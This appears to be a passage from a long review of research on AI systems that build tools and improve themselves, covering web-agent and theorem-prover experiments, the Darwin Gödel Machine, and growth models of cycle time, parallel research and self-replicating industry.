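The starting scores differ because each framework presents web pages to the model differently. Hybrid-Agent provides only text, while the other two add screenshots. In Hybrid-Agent, GPT-5 with hundreds of human-made tools scored 49.9%, slightly below the 52.9% it scored in WALT with no tools, so some of the tools' benefit in Hybrid-Agent might come from compensating for the missing screenshots. That can't explain all of it, because when Lou and colleagues added screenshots to Hybrid-Agent on two of the sites, the tools still raised GPT-5's score by 6 points on one and 16 on the other.

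Lou and colleagues conclude that tools reliably help only models that are clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. GPT-5-mini wrote the tools in WALT. The three models that scored lower than GPT-5-mini without tools improved on both sets of tasks when given them, while GPT-5 did worse on both. GPT-4o wrote the tools in SkillWeaver, where it had earlier scored 22.6% without tools. Only GPT-5-nano started clearly below that score, and it was the only model that improved on both sets of tasks.

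One reason an optional tool can make a strong model worse is that many of SkillWeaver's tools are meant to do an entire task and depend on the page looking exactly as it did when GPT-4o wrote them. When such a tool fails partway through, the agent has to work out what happened and recover. Lou and colleagues rewrote the same tools as plain instructions. For example, the program that ships an order became a series of steps, such as opening the list of orders, finding the right one and creating an invoice. GPT-5 did better with these instructions than with the tools or with nothing, presumably because it could follow the useful steps and skip the rest. GPT-5-nano did better with programs it could simply run than with the instructions.

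### When a model uses its own tools

In a smaller test, Lou and colleagues varied which model wrote the tools. They tested SkillWeaver on the shop's admin pages and WALT on the forum. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed on the admin pages, then on the forum.

| Source of the tools | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 43.4 / 47.4 | 25.3 / 38.6 | 9.9 / 17.5 |
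| GPT-4o | 42.9 / 37.7 | 28.6 / 31.6 | 12.1 / 24.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 / 39.5 | 29.7 / 33.3 | 16.5 / 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 44.5 / 48.2 | 31.3 / 43.0 | 17.6 / 29.8 |

GPT-5 gained about one point from its own tools on each site. That is two extra tasks out of 182 on the admin pages and about one on the forum, which could easily be luck. GPT-5-mini gained 4.4 points from its own tools on one site and lost 5.3 on the other. GPT-5's tools helped GPT-5-nano more, raising its scores by 7.7 and 12.3 points on the two sites.

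Tool-building can reinforce itself only if the AI that makes the tools becomes more capable by using them. If GPT-5's tools help GPT-5-nano a lot but GPT-5 hardly at all, then they bring weaker systems closer to the strongest one without making the strongest much more capable. Even with GPT-5's tools, GPT-5-nano completed fewer than two-thirds as many tasks as GPT-5 did without any.

This is still far from a test of the loop, because nobody had GPT-5 use its first set of tools to write a second. It isn't clear how that would have helped, since a tool for running an online shop is no use for writing code. The one-point gain was in using websites, not in making tools, so we can't treat it as an estimate of Yudkowsky's k (the size of each gain relative to the last).

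The comparison with human-made tools isn't quite fair to the models either, because Hybrid-Agent's interfaces connect directly to a website's server, while the tools in SkillWeaver and WALT mostly automate what a user can do in a browser. Part of the gap therefore comes from this difference in access, and a model with access to the server might write much better tools. Stronger models also wrote better tools. On both sites, every model did better with GPT-5's tools than with GPT-4o's. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and a 2026 model would probably write better tools, but it would also need them less. We can't tell from the test which effect would be larger.

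### Large libraries and little reuse

A large library takes effort to use. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies charge per token. In all three frameworks, agents generally used more tokens when they had tools, and the increase was largest in Hybrid-Agent, which has hundreds of interfaces. Hybrid-Agent's agents also took more steps per task with tools, because they had to search for an interface, choose one and read about it. The number of steps stayed about the same in SkillWeaver and fell only in WALT, which has the smallest library. The payback condition includes these extra tokens and steps as the effort of finding a tool.

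But Hybrid-Agent also had by far the largest gains, so a big library can be worthwhile if its tools are good and cover most of what people want to do. Hybrid-Agent combined two or more tools in 52% of WebArena tasks, compared with 25% for SkillWeaver and 18% for WALT. Many of SkillWeaver's tools were never used in any of the tasks.

Reuse was even rarer when researchers checked for it in mathematics. LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. It is supposed to build up a library of lemmas, small proven results that can help with many larger proofs. One part of the system, the prover, writes proofs and lists lemmas it might need. Another, the evolver, proves those lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. When LEGO-Prover came out, its developers reported the best results yet on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems,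 and credited the growing library.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined the published logs of LEGO-Prover, which had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of these were in the model's prompt when it solved a problem. Of those, one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. The total rises only to six if it includes every lemma whose name appeared in a second solution, even with different content.

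The logs cover only the prover's successful attempts, so the evolver could still have been using old lemmas to build new ones. That kind of reuse would be more interesting here, because tools would be helping to make tools. To check whether any form of sharing mattered, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem a separate library, so nothing learned on one problem could help with another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original. But their budget covered just 12 problems, which left few chances for a shared library to be useful.

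Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also examined TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve problems from school and competition mathematics. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each problem. In five it works without its library of saved functions, in five it writes a new function, and in five it tries to use an old one. After 3,201 problems it had learned 15 functions and reused two of them, in three correct answers altogether. One tests whether a number is a perfect square and the other whether it is prime. When the researchers stopped TroVE from using its library and used the spare attempts for new solutions, its score on number theory problems rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

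If the lemmas don't explain LEGO-Prover's good results, the extra computing resources it uses might. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) compared it with a simpler method that asks the model for a proof directly. When both methods had the same number of attempts with GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as many resources, mainly because the evolver runs alongside the prover. With equal resources, the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. With GPT-4o-mini, which they ran on the full test set, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% and the simpler method 35.9% when resources were equal.

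No lemma appeared word for word in two successful proofs with any of the three models the researchers tried. They also looked for looser reuse, in case the model was copying lemmas with small changes. For each lemma, they measured how many of its words you would have to delete or replace to find it in a given proof. Lemmas from the library resembled the proof of one problem more than other lemmas did, but they resembled the proofs of two problems no more than chance would suggest. So LEGO-Prover wrote lemmas that helped with the problem at hand, but it didn't reuse them on later problems.

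I find the equal-budget comparison the most useful part of this work, because hardly anyone else makes it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues say they know of no other study of this kind that controls for budget. Lou and colleagues didn't, and their agents used more tokens with tools than without. The gain from human-made interfaces might therefore be smaller with equal budgets, although GPT-5's 13-point gain could shrink a fair amount without disappearing.

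The results also depend on the choice of problems. People who write competition problems try to make each one different, and the operations that recur, such as testing for primes, are mostly in Python's standard libraries already. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics problems they gave TroVE contain little that can be reused. These audits are evidence against the claim that LEGO-Prover and TroVE improved by building libraries, but we shouldn't expect the same result where the same subproblem comes up every day.

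### Noticing that a tool would help

LEGO-Prover and TroVE make tools because their designers instructed them to. Without that instruction, an agent would have to recognise that a tool was worth making. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues made a game to test whether agents can do this, and named it after Lomekwi, the Kenyan site of the oldest known stone tools.

The agent faces about ten locked doors. Each time it examines a door, a random key falls out, along with a shard of one of several types. Combining one particular pair of shard types makes a machine that produces the key to any door. The agent can build the machine or keep examining doors until it has every key. With ten keys, the second approach takes about 39 actions on average, 29 to collect the keys and ten to open the doors. The agent has a budget 20% larger than that, or 47 actions, so it can win without the machine but may well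 run out. All the objects have random letters for names, so the model can't guess from its training what they do.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the chance of success, S, as follows:

S = C × R × E + G

C (curiosity) is the chance that the agent ever holds the right pair of shards. R (recognition) is the chance that it then builds the machine, and E (efficiency) is the chance that it wins once it has the machine. G is the chance that it wins without the machine. Suppose C and E are both 0.9. If R falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the first term, C × R × E, drops from 0.65 to 0.32. If G rises by the same amount, S stays the same, so a benchmark that reports only S would not show the change.

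Something like this happened with real models. Larger models generally won more often and were generally better at finding the shards and using the machine, but they were less likely to build it. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights built it less often than one with 4 billion.

In a second experiment, the agent had to do long division and could try several unlabelled tools, one of which would give the answer. The smallest Qwen3.5 model found that tool 29% of the time and the largest only 2%, but the largest solved far more problems because it did 157 of 180 by hand. I wouldn't call its low rate a failure, since a model that can do the division itself can reasonably skip the unlabelled tools. An older model, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, is more worrying. It solved none of its problems by hand and still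 found the working tool only 6% of the time.

Adding to the prompt that one of the tools could solve the problem raised Qwen3's result from 6% to 85% and the large Qwen3.5 model's from 2% to 60%. So the models were able to search for the tool but usually didn't without this hint. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, this corresponds to a low g, the chance of noticing an opportunity. A person can fix this by adding a sentence to the prompt, but an AI making tools on its own has nobody to add it. However, these were fairly small models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suspect that recognition improves again in larger ones.

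An agent that is good at solving problems by hand has less reason to make tools, even if a tool would save much work later. It can do well on every task without building anything that makes the next one easier.

### Where writing code clearly helps

The results are much better for code that does long, exact calculations. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data.) The formula takes 1s and 0s as input and outputs a 1 or a 0. At each step, the model sees the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and has to choose the next term from 220 possibilities. It must first work out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel that out. More terms make the calculation longer but never require a new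 idea.

Two leading models from 2026 could do this only when the formula was short.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

This is probably because small errors add up. A model that gets each operation right 99% of the time will get through 255 operations without a mistake only about 8% of the time. A computer running a program doesn't make such mistakes, so the model only has to write the program correctly once.

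The models evidently did better because they could run their code, not because writing it made them think more carefully. Koplow and colleagues tested this with two smaller models. They let each model solve a step with code, then gave it the next step with the working program still in view but didn't let it run anything. Both models scored under 1%, and three chances to revise their answers didn't help.

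With the same weights, a model goes from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding, a far larger effect than any of the library experiments shows. But the models wrote a program for each problem and kept none of them. People supplied the crucial tool, the one that runs the code, and a model gets that benefit only once, as with Yudkowsky's ordinary compiler.

Saved tools do get a lot of use in one Amazon system. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms at the company's warehouse loading docks. It follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether an error rate is above a threshold. The agent used to write new code for each check whenever an alarm went off, which took 10 to 20 exchanges with the model per check. Now a larger model writes a tool for each decision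 point in advance.

The written procedure leaves out details such as the names of data fields and what to do about missing values. So the system first has an agent carry out each check on three real cases, and the tool-maker reads the record. The tool-maker then writes a tool, tests it on past cases with known answers, and has up to three rounds to repair it. A tool counted as perfect if it was correct on every one of about 100 to 200 cases that the tool-maker hadn't seen. The tool-maker produced a perfect tool 75.7% of the time from the written procedure alone, 84.9% with the record added, 89.3% with repairs added instead, and 94.5% with both. Of the 44 tools that Amazon put to use, 42 were perfect.

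With the tools, the typical time to diagnose an alarm fell by 42%. In tests on 1,500 past alarms, the share of wrong diagnoses fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The tools also seem to have paid for themselves quickly. Writing all 44 took about 800,000 tokens, and they save roughly 8,800 tokens of output per alarm, so they would break even after about 90 alarms. Amazon has used them on more than 5,000. (This is only a rough comparison, because the larger model's tokens cost more and the figure leaves out the work of preparing the test cases.)

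A company reported these numbers about its own system, but they fit the other evidence. The same 44 checks recur with every alarm, their correct answers are known, and someone has already decided which tools to make. LEGO-Prover also had correct answers to test against, but hardly any of its subproblems recurred.

But Amazon's tools, such as one that checks an error rate, don't help the model write new ones, and no more than 44 are useful unless people change the procedure. Repairs also had diminishing returns. In tests without the record of real cases, where the model saw only which cases failed, the share of perfect tools levelled off at about 92.5%. When the model wrote a short diagnosis before each repair, the share reached 94.3% by the tenth round. Most of the errors left in the full system came from four decision points where the instructions were unclear or the test cases were incomplete.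 After people clarified the instructions and added cases, the share rose to 99.9%.

### Training the tool-maker

In all the experiments so far, the weights of the model that wrote the tools stayed fixed. Amazon trained the smaller models that use the tools, but that training doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The agent trained to use the tools got 98.2% of diagnoses right with them switched on and 96.9% with them off, about the same as an agent trained without them (97.2%).

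A fixed model can't learn from experience which kinds of tool are useful. Tam and colleagues addressed this with SMITH, a method that trains a single model to both write and use tools. In half of the training, the model sees four solved examples of a type of puzzle, such as converting numbers between bases, and writes a function along with a description of its inputs. The reward depends mostly on whether a recent copy of the same model can solve 16 harder puzzles by calling the function. A function therefore gets little reward if it works only on the easy examples or has a confusing description. In the other half, the model has to solve puzzles with stored tools, and it sees only their descriptions.

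Tam and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion weights this way on 13 types of puzzle and tested it on ten others. It solved 79.9% of the new puzzles with its own tools, compared with 58.3% for the same model without this training and 74.1% for a model with 30 billion weights that also lacked it. The gain depended on training the same model to write and use tools. When Tam and colleagues trained one model to write tools and another to use them, the pair solved only 58.9%.

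The 30-billion-weight model also did better with the small model's tools than with its own, averaging 76.6% compared with 70.2% across 25 types of task. The difference was greatest for questions about very large tables, where it scored 38.8% with the small model's tools and 0.7% with its own.

This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that tools help only models weaker than the one that wrote them, at least if "weaker" means smaller or less capable in general. But after training, the small model was the better toolmaker of the two. Perhaps the maker's skill at making tools is what matters, and general ability is only a rough guide to that skill. If so, GPT-5's one-point gain from its own tools reflects its lack of practice at making them more than the limits of tool-making.

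SMITH's puzzles are close to ideal for a tool-maker because they have exact answers and one function can solve every puzzle of a given type. The largest model that Tam and colleagues trained has 8 billion weights, and they say it is an open question whether the gains would persist at 70 billion or more. The training improved the model's tools, but nothing the model built made the training go faster or further, and they did not test whether the tools help to train a better tool-maker.

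Some agents try to improve the code they use to change themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code, including its tools for viewing and changing files. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its underlying language model stays fixed. Over 80 rounds, its best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The score rose less when the researchers kept the part that writes the changes fixed, so the later gains depended partly on the earlier ones.

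That makes it the closest of these experiments to self-reinforcing improvement, but it doesn't show accelerating growth. A rise of 30 points over 80 rounds averages less than 0.4 points a round, and the score can't go above 100%. Some of the improvement could also be catching up, since the first version was a very simple agent and engineers had already built much better ones around similar models. Every version still relies on the same language model, which limits how much improving the code around it can help.

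## How short can the cycle from one tool to the next become?

How much a tool-maker improves in a year depends on the gain from each round and on how many rounds fit into the year. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, took 80 rounds to raise its score by 30 points. The cycle time, from one improvement to the next one it helps to make, may be minutes for an AI that edits its own code and years for a company that builds chip factories.

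Most growth models leave out cycle time. An equation like dA/dt = kA^p treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. But an AI can't use a new program, model or chip until it is finished. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. A smooth curve is a good approximation for steps that short, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

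In the earlier model dA/dt = 0.1A², A starts at 1 and becomes infinite at year 10. If new tools arrive once a year instead of continuously, and each year's tools add 0.1A², A is only about 6 after ten years. It then reaches 58 in year 13, about 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16. The growth rate still rises past every fixed value, but A is finite on every date.

### Ord's theorem

Let T_n be the length of the nth cycle and ΔA_n the ability gained in it. Ord proves that when improvements arrive in steps, there is a finite-time singularity if and only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit:

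Σ T_n < ∞ and Σ ΔA_n = ∞

He calls the condition on cycle times the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.

To prove this, first suppose the cycle times have an infinite sum. Then only finitely many cycles can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. Now suppose infinitely many cycles fit into 48 months. If their gains have a finite sum, A has a ceiling. If the gains add up without limit, A passes every finite level before month 48, so there is a singularity.

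If the cycle time is fixed, therefore, larger gains can't make ability infinite in a finite time. Suppose an AI finishes one tool a month and each tool squares its ability. If its ability starts at 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after a year the number has 1,234 digits. But ability is still finite, because the AI has completed only twelve cycles and each gain was finite.

Even shrinking gains can produce a singularity if the cycles get shorter fast enough. Suppose the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in Yampolskiy's example, and the cycles last one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on. The total gain grows without limit, and all the cycles fit into two months, so there is a singularity at the end of the second month.

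That example also shows that a singularity can matter little in practice. After 30 cycles, A is only about 5, although the latest cycle would have lasted about five milliseconds. Any real AI would have reached some limit on its speed long before then. The AI that squares its ability every month has no singularity, yet it becomes far more capable. We can use the theorem to identify which models produce an infinity, but not which AI would be more capable on any date of practical interest.

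Ord warns against confusing cycle time with doubling time. The AI that squares its ability each month doubles it once in the first month, twice in the second and four times in the third. Its doubling time falls from a month to two weeks to one week and keeps shrinking towards zero, while its cycle time stays at one month. Someone who tracked only doubling times could easily predict a singularity wrongly. Ord suggests it may be worth requiring leading AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for training new models.

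Infinitely many cycles can fit into a finite time only if the cycle times shrink fairly quickly. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, have a total that grows without limit, while cycles of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, add up to about 1.6 years. Even 1/n^1.01 years for the nth cycle is just fast enough to keep the total finite.

### When faster computers design faster computers

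Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out an early model of this kind. In Ord's simplified version, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, like the engineers in Yudkowsky's story about Intel. Each doubling in speed therefore takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 24 months, the next four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After n doublings, 48 − 48/2^n months have passed, so the singularity comes at month 48.

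The original model is slower and includes the cost of the computers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that human computer scientists were doubling the computing power per dollar every four years. People then start buying AI computer scientists. Let c be the size of the whole research community, with the human part equal to 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. If R is the rate of spending, then

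dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

In the left-hand equation, the community grows faster when computers are cheaper. In the right-hand one, computers get cheaper faster when the community is larger, and 0.173 makes x double in four years when c is 1. At R = 1, a year of spending at the starting prices would buy as many AI researchers as there are human researchers.

Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and about 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because cheaper computers eventually account for most of the growth. He didn't believe c would really become infinite, and said such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weakest assumption was that new computing technologies would keep arriving. But he considered it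 very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years he calculated for an R of 0.1.

Solomonoff's model relies on Moore's law being exponential. The roboticist Hans Moravec asked whether a weaker assumption would be enough. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, perhaps because knowledge makes computers both faster and more numerous, there is a singularity, a result Moravec had not expected.

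Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity in finite time and growth that never does. If x starts at 1, dx/dt = x^1.01 reaches a singularity at t = 100, but dx/dt = x(1 + log x) never reaches one. Ord later found the boundary in the same place.

The same boundary appears when computers improve in generations. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, and the first cycle takes 24 months, the cycles take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, and their total grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the cycles take 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months and so on, and their total stays just under 40 months. The model can therefore produce a singularity even if speed doesn't double every generation, but speed has to keep rising forever, and the time needed to design and build each generation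 has to fall along with it.

### A floor of one month

If no cycle can take less than a month, the first five doublings in Ord's version of the Solomonoff model still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and A reaches 32 at month 46.5. The next doubling would have taken about three weeks, but it now takes a month, as does every later one. At month 48, when A would have become infinite without the one-month minimum, it is 64. With twelve doublings a year, A grows by a factor of 4,096 annually, so it reaches 131,072 a year after the fifth doubling.

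This growth rate is bounded, but it is far higher than any in economic history. The effect of a floor on cycle length depends on how low it is. The table assumes that each cycle doubles A, that the first takes 24 months, and that each later one takes half as long as the one before until cycles reach the floor.

| Shortest possible cycle | Yearly growth once cycles reach the floor | Time until A is a million |
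|---|---|---|
| No floor | No limit | 4 years |
| One week | about 5 × 10^15-fold | 4 years and 3 months |
| One month | 4,096-fold | 5 years and 2 months |
| Six months | 4-fold | 12 years |
| One year | 2-fold | 21 years |

A minimum cycle time of one week rules out a singularity but delays the millionfold improvement by only about three months. A minimum of one year delays it by 17 years. For most practical purposes, the length of the minimum matters much more than whether the cycle time could reach zero.

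A floor on cycle time doesn't by itself limit the growth rate. The AI that squared its ability had a fixed cycle time of one month, and its growth rate still rose without bound. The growth rate in the table stays bounded because each cycle multiplies A by the same factor. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount to A, a floor would make growth linear. Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible but has no measurements to support it.

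Ord expects a minimum cycle length because the shortest cycles change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent can redesign its own scaffold, the code that runs around the language model, in seconds. But if the model stays the same, he thinks the gains will soon run out. Larger improvements need slower cycles, such as developing a better way of training a model, which takes months. AI could shorten these cycles greatly, but each seems to involve something that takes a minimum amount of time. Eth and Davidson of Forethought considered an AI that keeps making its successor faster to train. That would produce a singularity if it continued forever, but they don't suggest that it could.

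Ord's claim that cycle times won't get arbitrarily close to zero is hard to dispute, but it would be true whether the shortest useful cycle lasted an hour or a decade. His argument is strong evidence against a singularity, but we can learn very little from it about how fast an AI could improve.

If there is a floor on cycle length, Ord thinks growth could go through several phases. At first, people do nearly all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the cycles are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, ability levels off near a ceiling. With a floor of one month and a ceiling somewhat above a million times the starting level, the growth rate would rise during only about five of the twenty doublings, and most of the improvement would happen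 in the fast exponential phase.

Ord doesn't find this reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### Research that has to happen in order

A tool-maker could try to shorten its cycles by putting more AI researchers to work, but this helps only if they can do different parts of the work at the same time. Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes an early objection to Moravec's equations by the programmer Hal Finney. Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, along with losses from coordinating more and more computers and people.

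Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, develops the point about coordination in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts from a difference between production and research. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by building a second copy of its factory, but it gains nothing from doubling its research staff if the new team makes the same discovery as the old one.

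The exponent λ in the research equation already allows for some duplicated work. But even with λ = 0.5, the equation implies that a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast, and that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in however short a time. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test one improvement before they know what to try next. If a redesign needs ten rounds of tests and each round takes a week, no team can finish it in less than ten weeks.

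Better tools can raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line could let the engineers run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives the software Anthropic has developed to coordinate teams of AI agents as an example. He proposes that research speed depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to use them at the same time.

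This changes the condition for accelerating growth. When the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, growth accelerates if the returns exponent, 1 + λ − β, is above 1. A simple way to add Trammell's limit is to suppose that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once is proportional to A^q. If q is below 1, that number eventually falls behind the number of researchers available. The returns exponent then becomes

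p = 1 + λq − β

The table uses the earlier example with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, in which A starts at 1 and grows by 10% a year at first. Its values for q below 1 rest on the assumption that the limit applies from the start.

| q | Returns exponent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.2 | Growth accelerates, with a singularity at year 50 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | Growth accelerates more slowly, with a singularity at year 100 |
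| 0.6 | 1.0 | Growth stays at 10% a year |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | The growth rate falls |

The first three rows correspond to cases that Trammell describes. If the ability to use researchers keeps up with their number, the usual result holds. If that ability grows somewhat more slowly, there is still a slower explosion. If it grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

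When q is below 1, growth accelerates only if the returns ratio λ/β is above 1/q. If q is 0.5, for example, the ratio has to be above 2, which is the top of Forethought's final range for AI software. So even a modest limit on parallel work could turn Forethought's "at least decently likely" explosion into an unlikely one. But nobody has estimated q. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to use them, so we can't learn much from history about what would happen if their number suddenly multiplied.

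AI research can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once. A model with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each just 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and no computer could store them all, let alone test them. Some of the calculations in training must also run in order, because each needs the result of the one before. With more chips, a company can do more training runs side by side, but to shorten a single chain of calculations it needs faster chips or some other technical advance.

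Coordination may be easier for AI than for people. New copies of a model start with all of the original's knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experimental results. Trammell expects that this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make teams of AI more diverse than teams of people.

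Trammell's limit also applies only to gains from having more researchers. If the AI gets better at choosing experiments, it might need three rounds of tests instead of ten, which would shorten each cycle without any extra parallel work. Trammell lists this as a separate way for AI to speed up research. His argument is therefore strongest against models in which researchers become more numerous but no smarter, such as the "labour explosion" described earlier.

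He proposes an experiment that could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers would give increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. Past some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. The researchers could then improve the tools for coordinating the agents and measure how far that point moves, which is roughly what q describes.

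### From a program to a chip factory

The cooling AI needs about five hours to design, build and test its heat program, but then has to wait much longer for its cutting machine. Cycle times vary greatly depending on the tool. In this table, the times for code, training methods and chip processes come from Ord, and those for machines and factories come from *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

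| What the AI makes | Typical time |
|---|---|
| New code around an existing model | Seconds |
| A standard industrial machine | Weeks from order to delivery |
| A better way of training a model | Months |
| A specialised machine | Sometimes more than a year |
| A factory | One to two years, or about six months at best |
| A successor to today's most advanced way of printing chips | Decades |

The last row refers to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips with very short-wavelength light. A new process like this requires new light sources, mirrors, materials and factories, and engineers can't fully test some of these until others are ready.

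An AI can go through many short cycles while it waits for a long one to end. If the cutting machine takes a year, the cooling AI has time to rewrite its heat program more than 1,700 times. But if each rewrite gains half as much as the last, the first ten would provide 99.9% of all the improvement possible without the new machine. The AI would finish those ten in about two days and have little left to gain from rewriting until the workshop delivered the machine. It could spend the rest of the year on other tools, but its progress on them would slow in the same way if they also depended on new hardware.

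AI could shorten the slow cycles too. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robots working day and night could build a factory in three to six months. That is much shorter than one to two years, but still hundreds of times longer than the heat program takes.

### Machines that copy themselves

A tool-maker that can build everything it needs doesn't have to wait for outside suppliers. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. His account appeared posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

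The machine contains a constructor, which can build any machine from a coded description, and a copier, which can duplicate any description. A controller sets what they do and in what order. The machine also carries a description of these three parts. To reproduce, the controller gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine.

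Von Neumann's machine uses the same description in two ways. The constructor follows it as a set of instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever. Living cells do something similar with DNA.

If each machine takes time T to make one copy, and every copy does the same, one machine becomes two, then four, then eight. The number of machines after time t is

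N = 2^(t/T)

With T equal to one year, there are 1,024 machines after ten years. More machines make more copies each year, but each copy still takes a year, so the number of machines grows exponentially at a constant rate. For that rate to rise, the machines would need a new design that they can copy faster. If the first generation took 12 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many generations would take 120 months in total. The number of machines would then pass every finite level within ten years, by Ord's theorem.

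More machines make an AI better at solving problems only if it can use their output, for example by running on the computers they make or by testing many designs at once. A thousand copies of the cooling AI's workshop can cut a thousand times as many channels as one workshop, but they can't cut finer ones.

Von Neumann also supplied his machine with all the parts it needed. A real factory needs steel, motors, chips and electricity, so it can copy itself only if someone builds more steel mills, chip factories and power stations. So the system that has to reproduce is closer to an entire industrial economy than to a single machine.

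### How fast could an automated economy double?

Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He starts from US government tables that show how much each of 398 industries buys from every other. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest growth possible if the economy reinvests everything it produces. He calls this the "Von Neumann growth rate", after von Neumann's theory of economic growth rather than his work on a machine with a constructor and a copier.

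Binder's main result is that the economy could double in about a year with today's production methods. Labour hardly slows this growth, because a robot that costs $30,000 to make and works nearly all the time at $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, which pays for the robot in about six weeks. If robots and computing each cost ten times as much as he expects and factories run no harder than they do now, the economy still doubles in just over two years. Doubling also takes around two years if people consume a moderate share of the output instead of reinvesting it all.

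Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar figure in *The industrial explosion* (2025). They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which makes them more productive. Robots then replace the workers, and fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. Finally, much smaller machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

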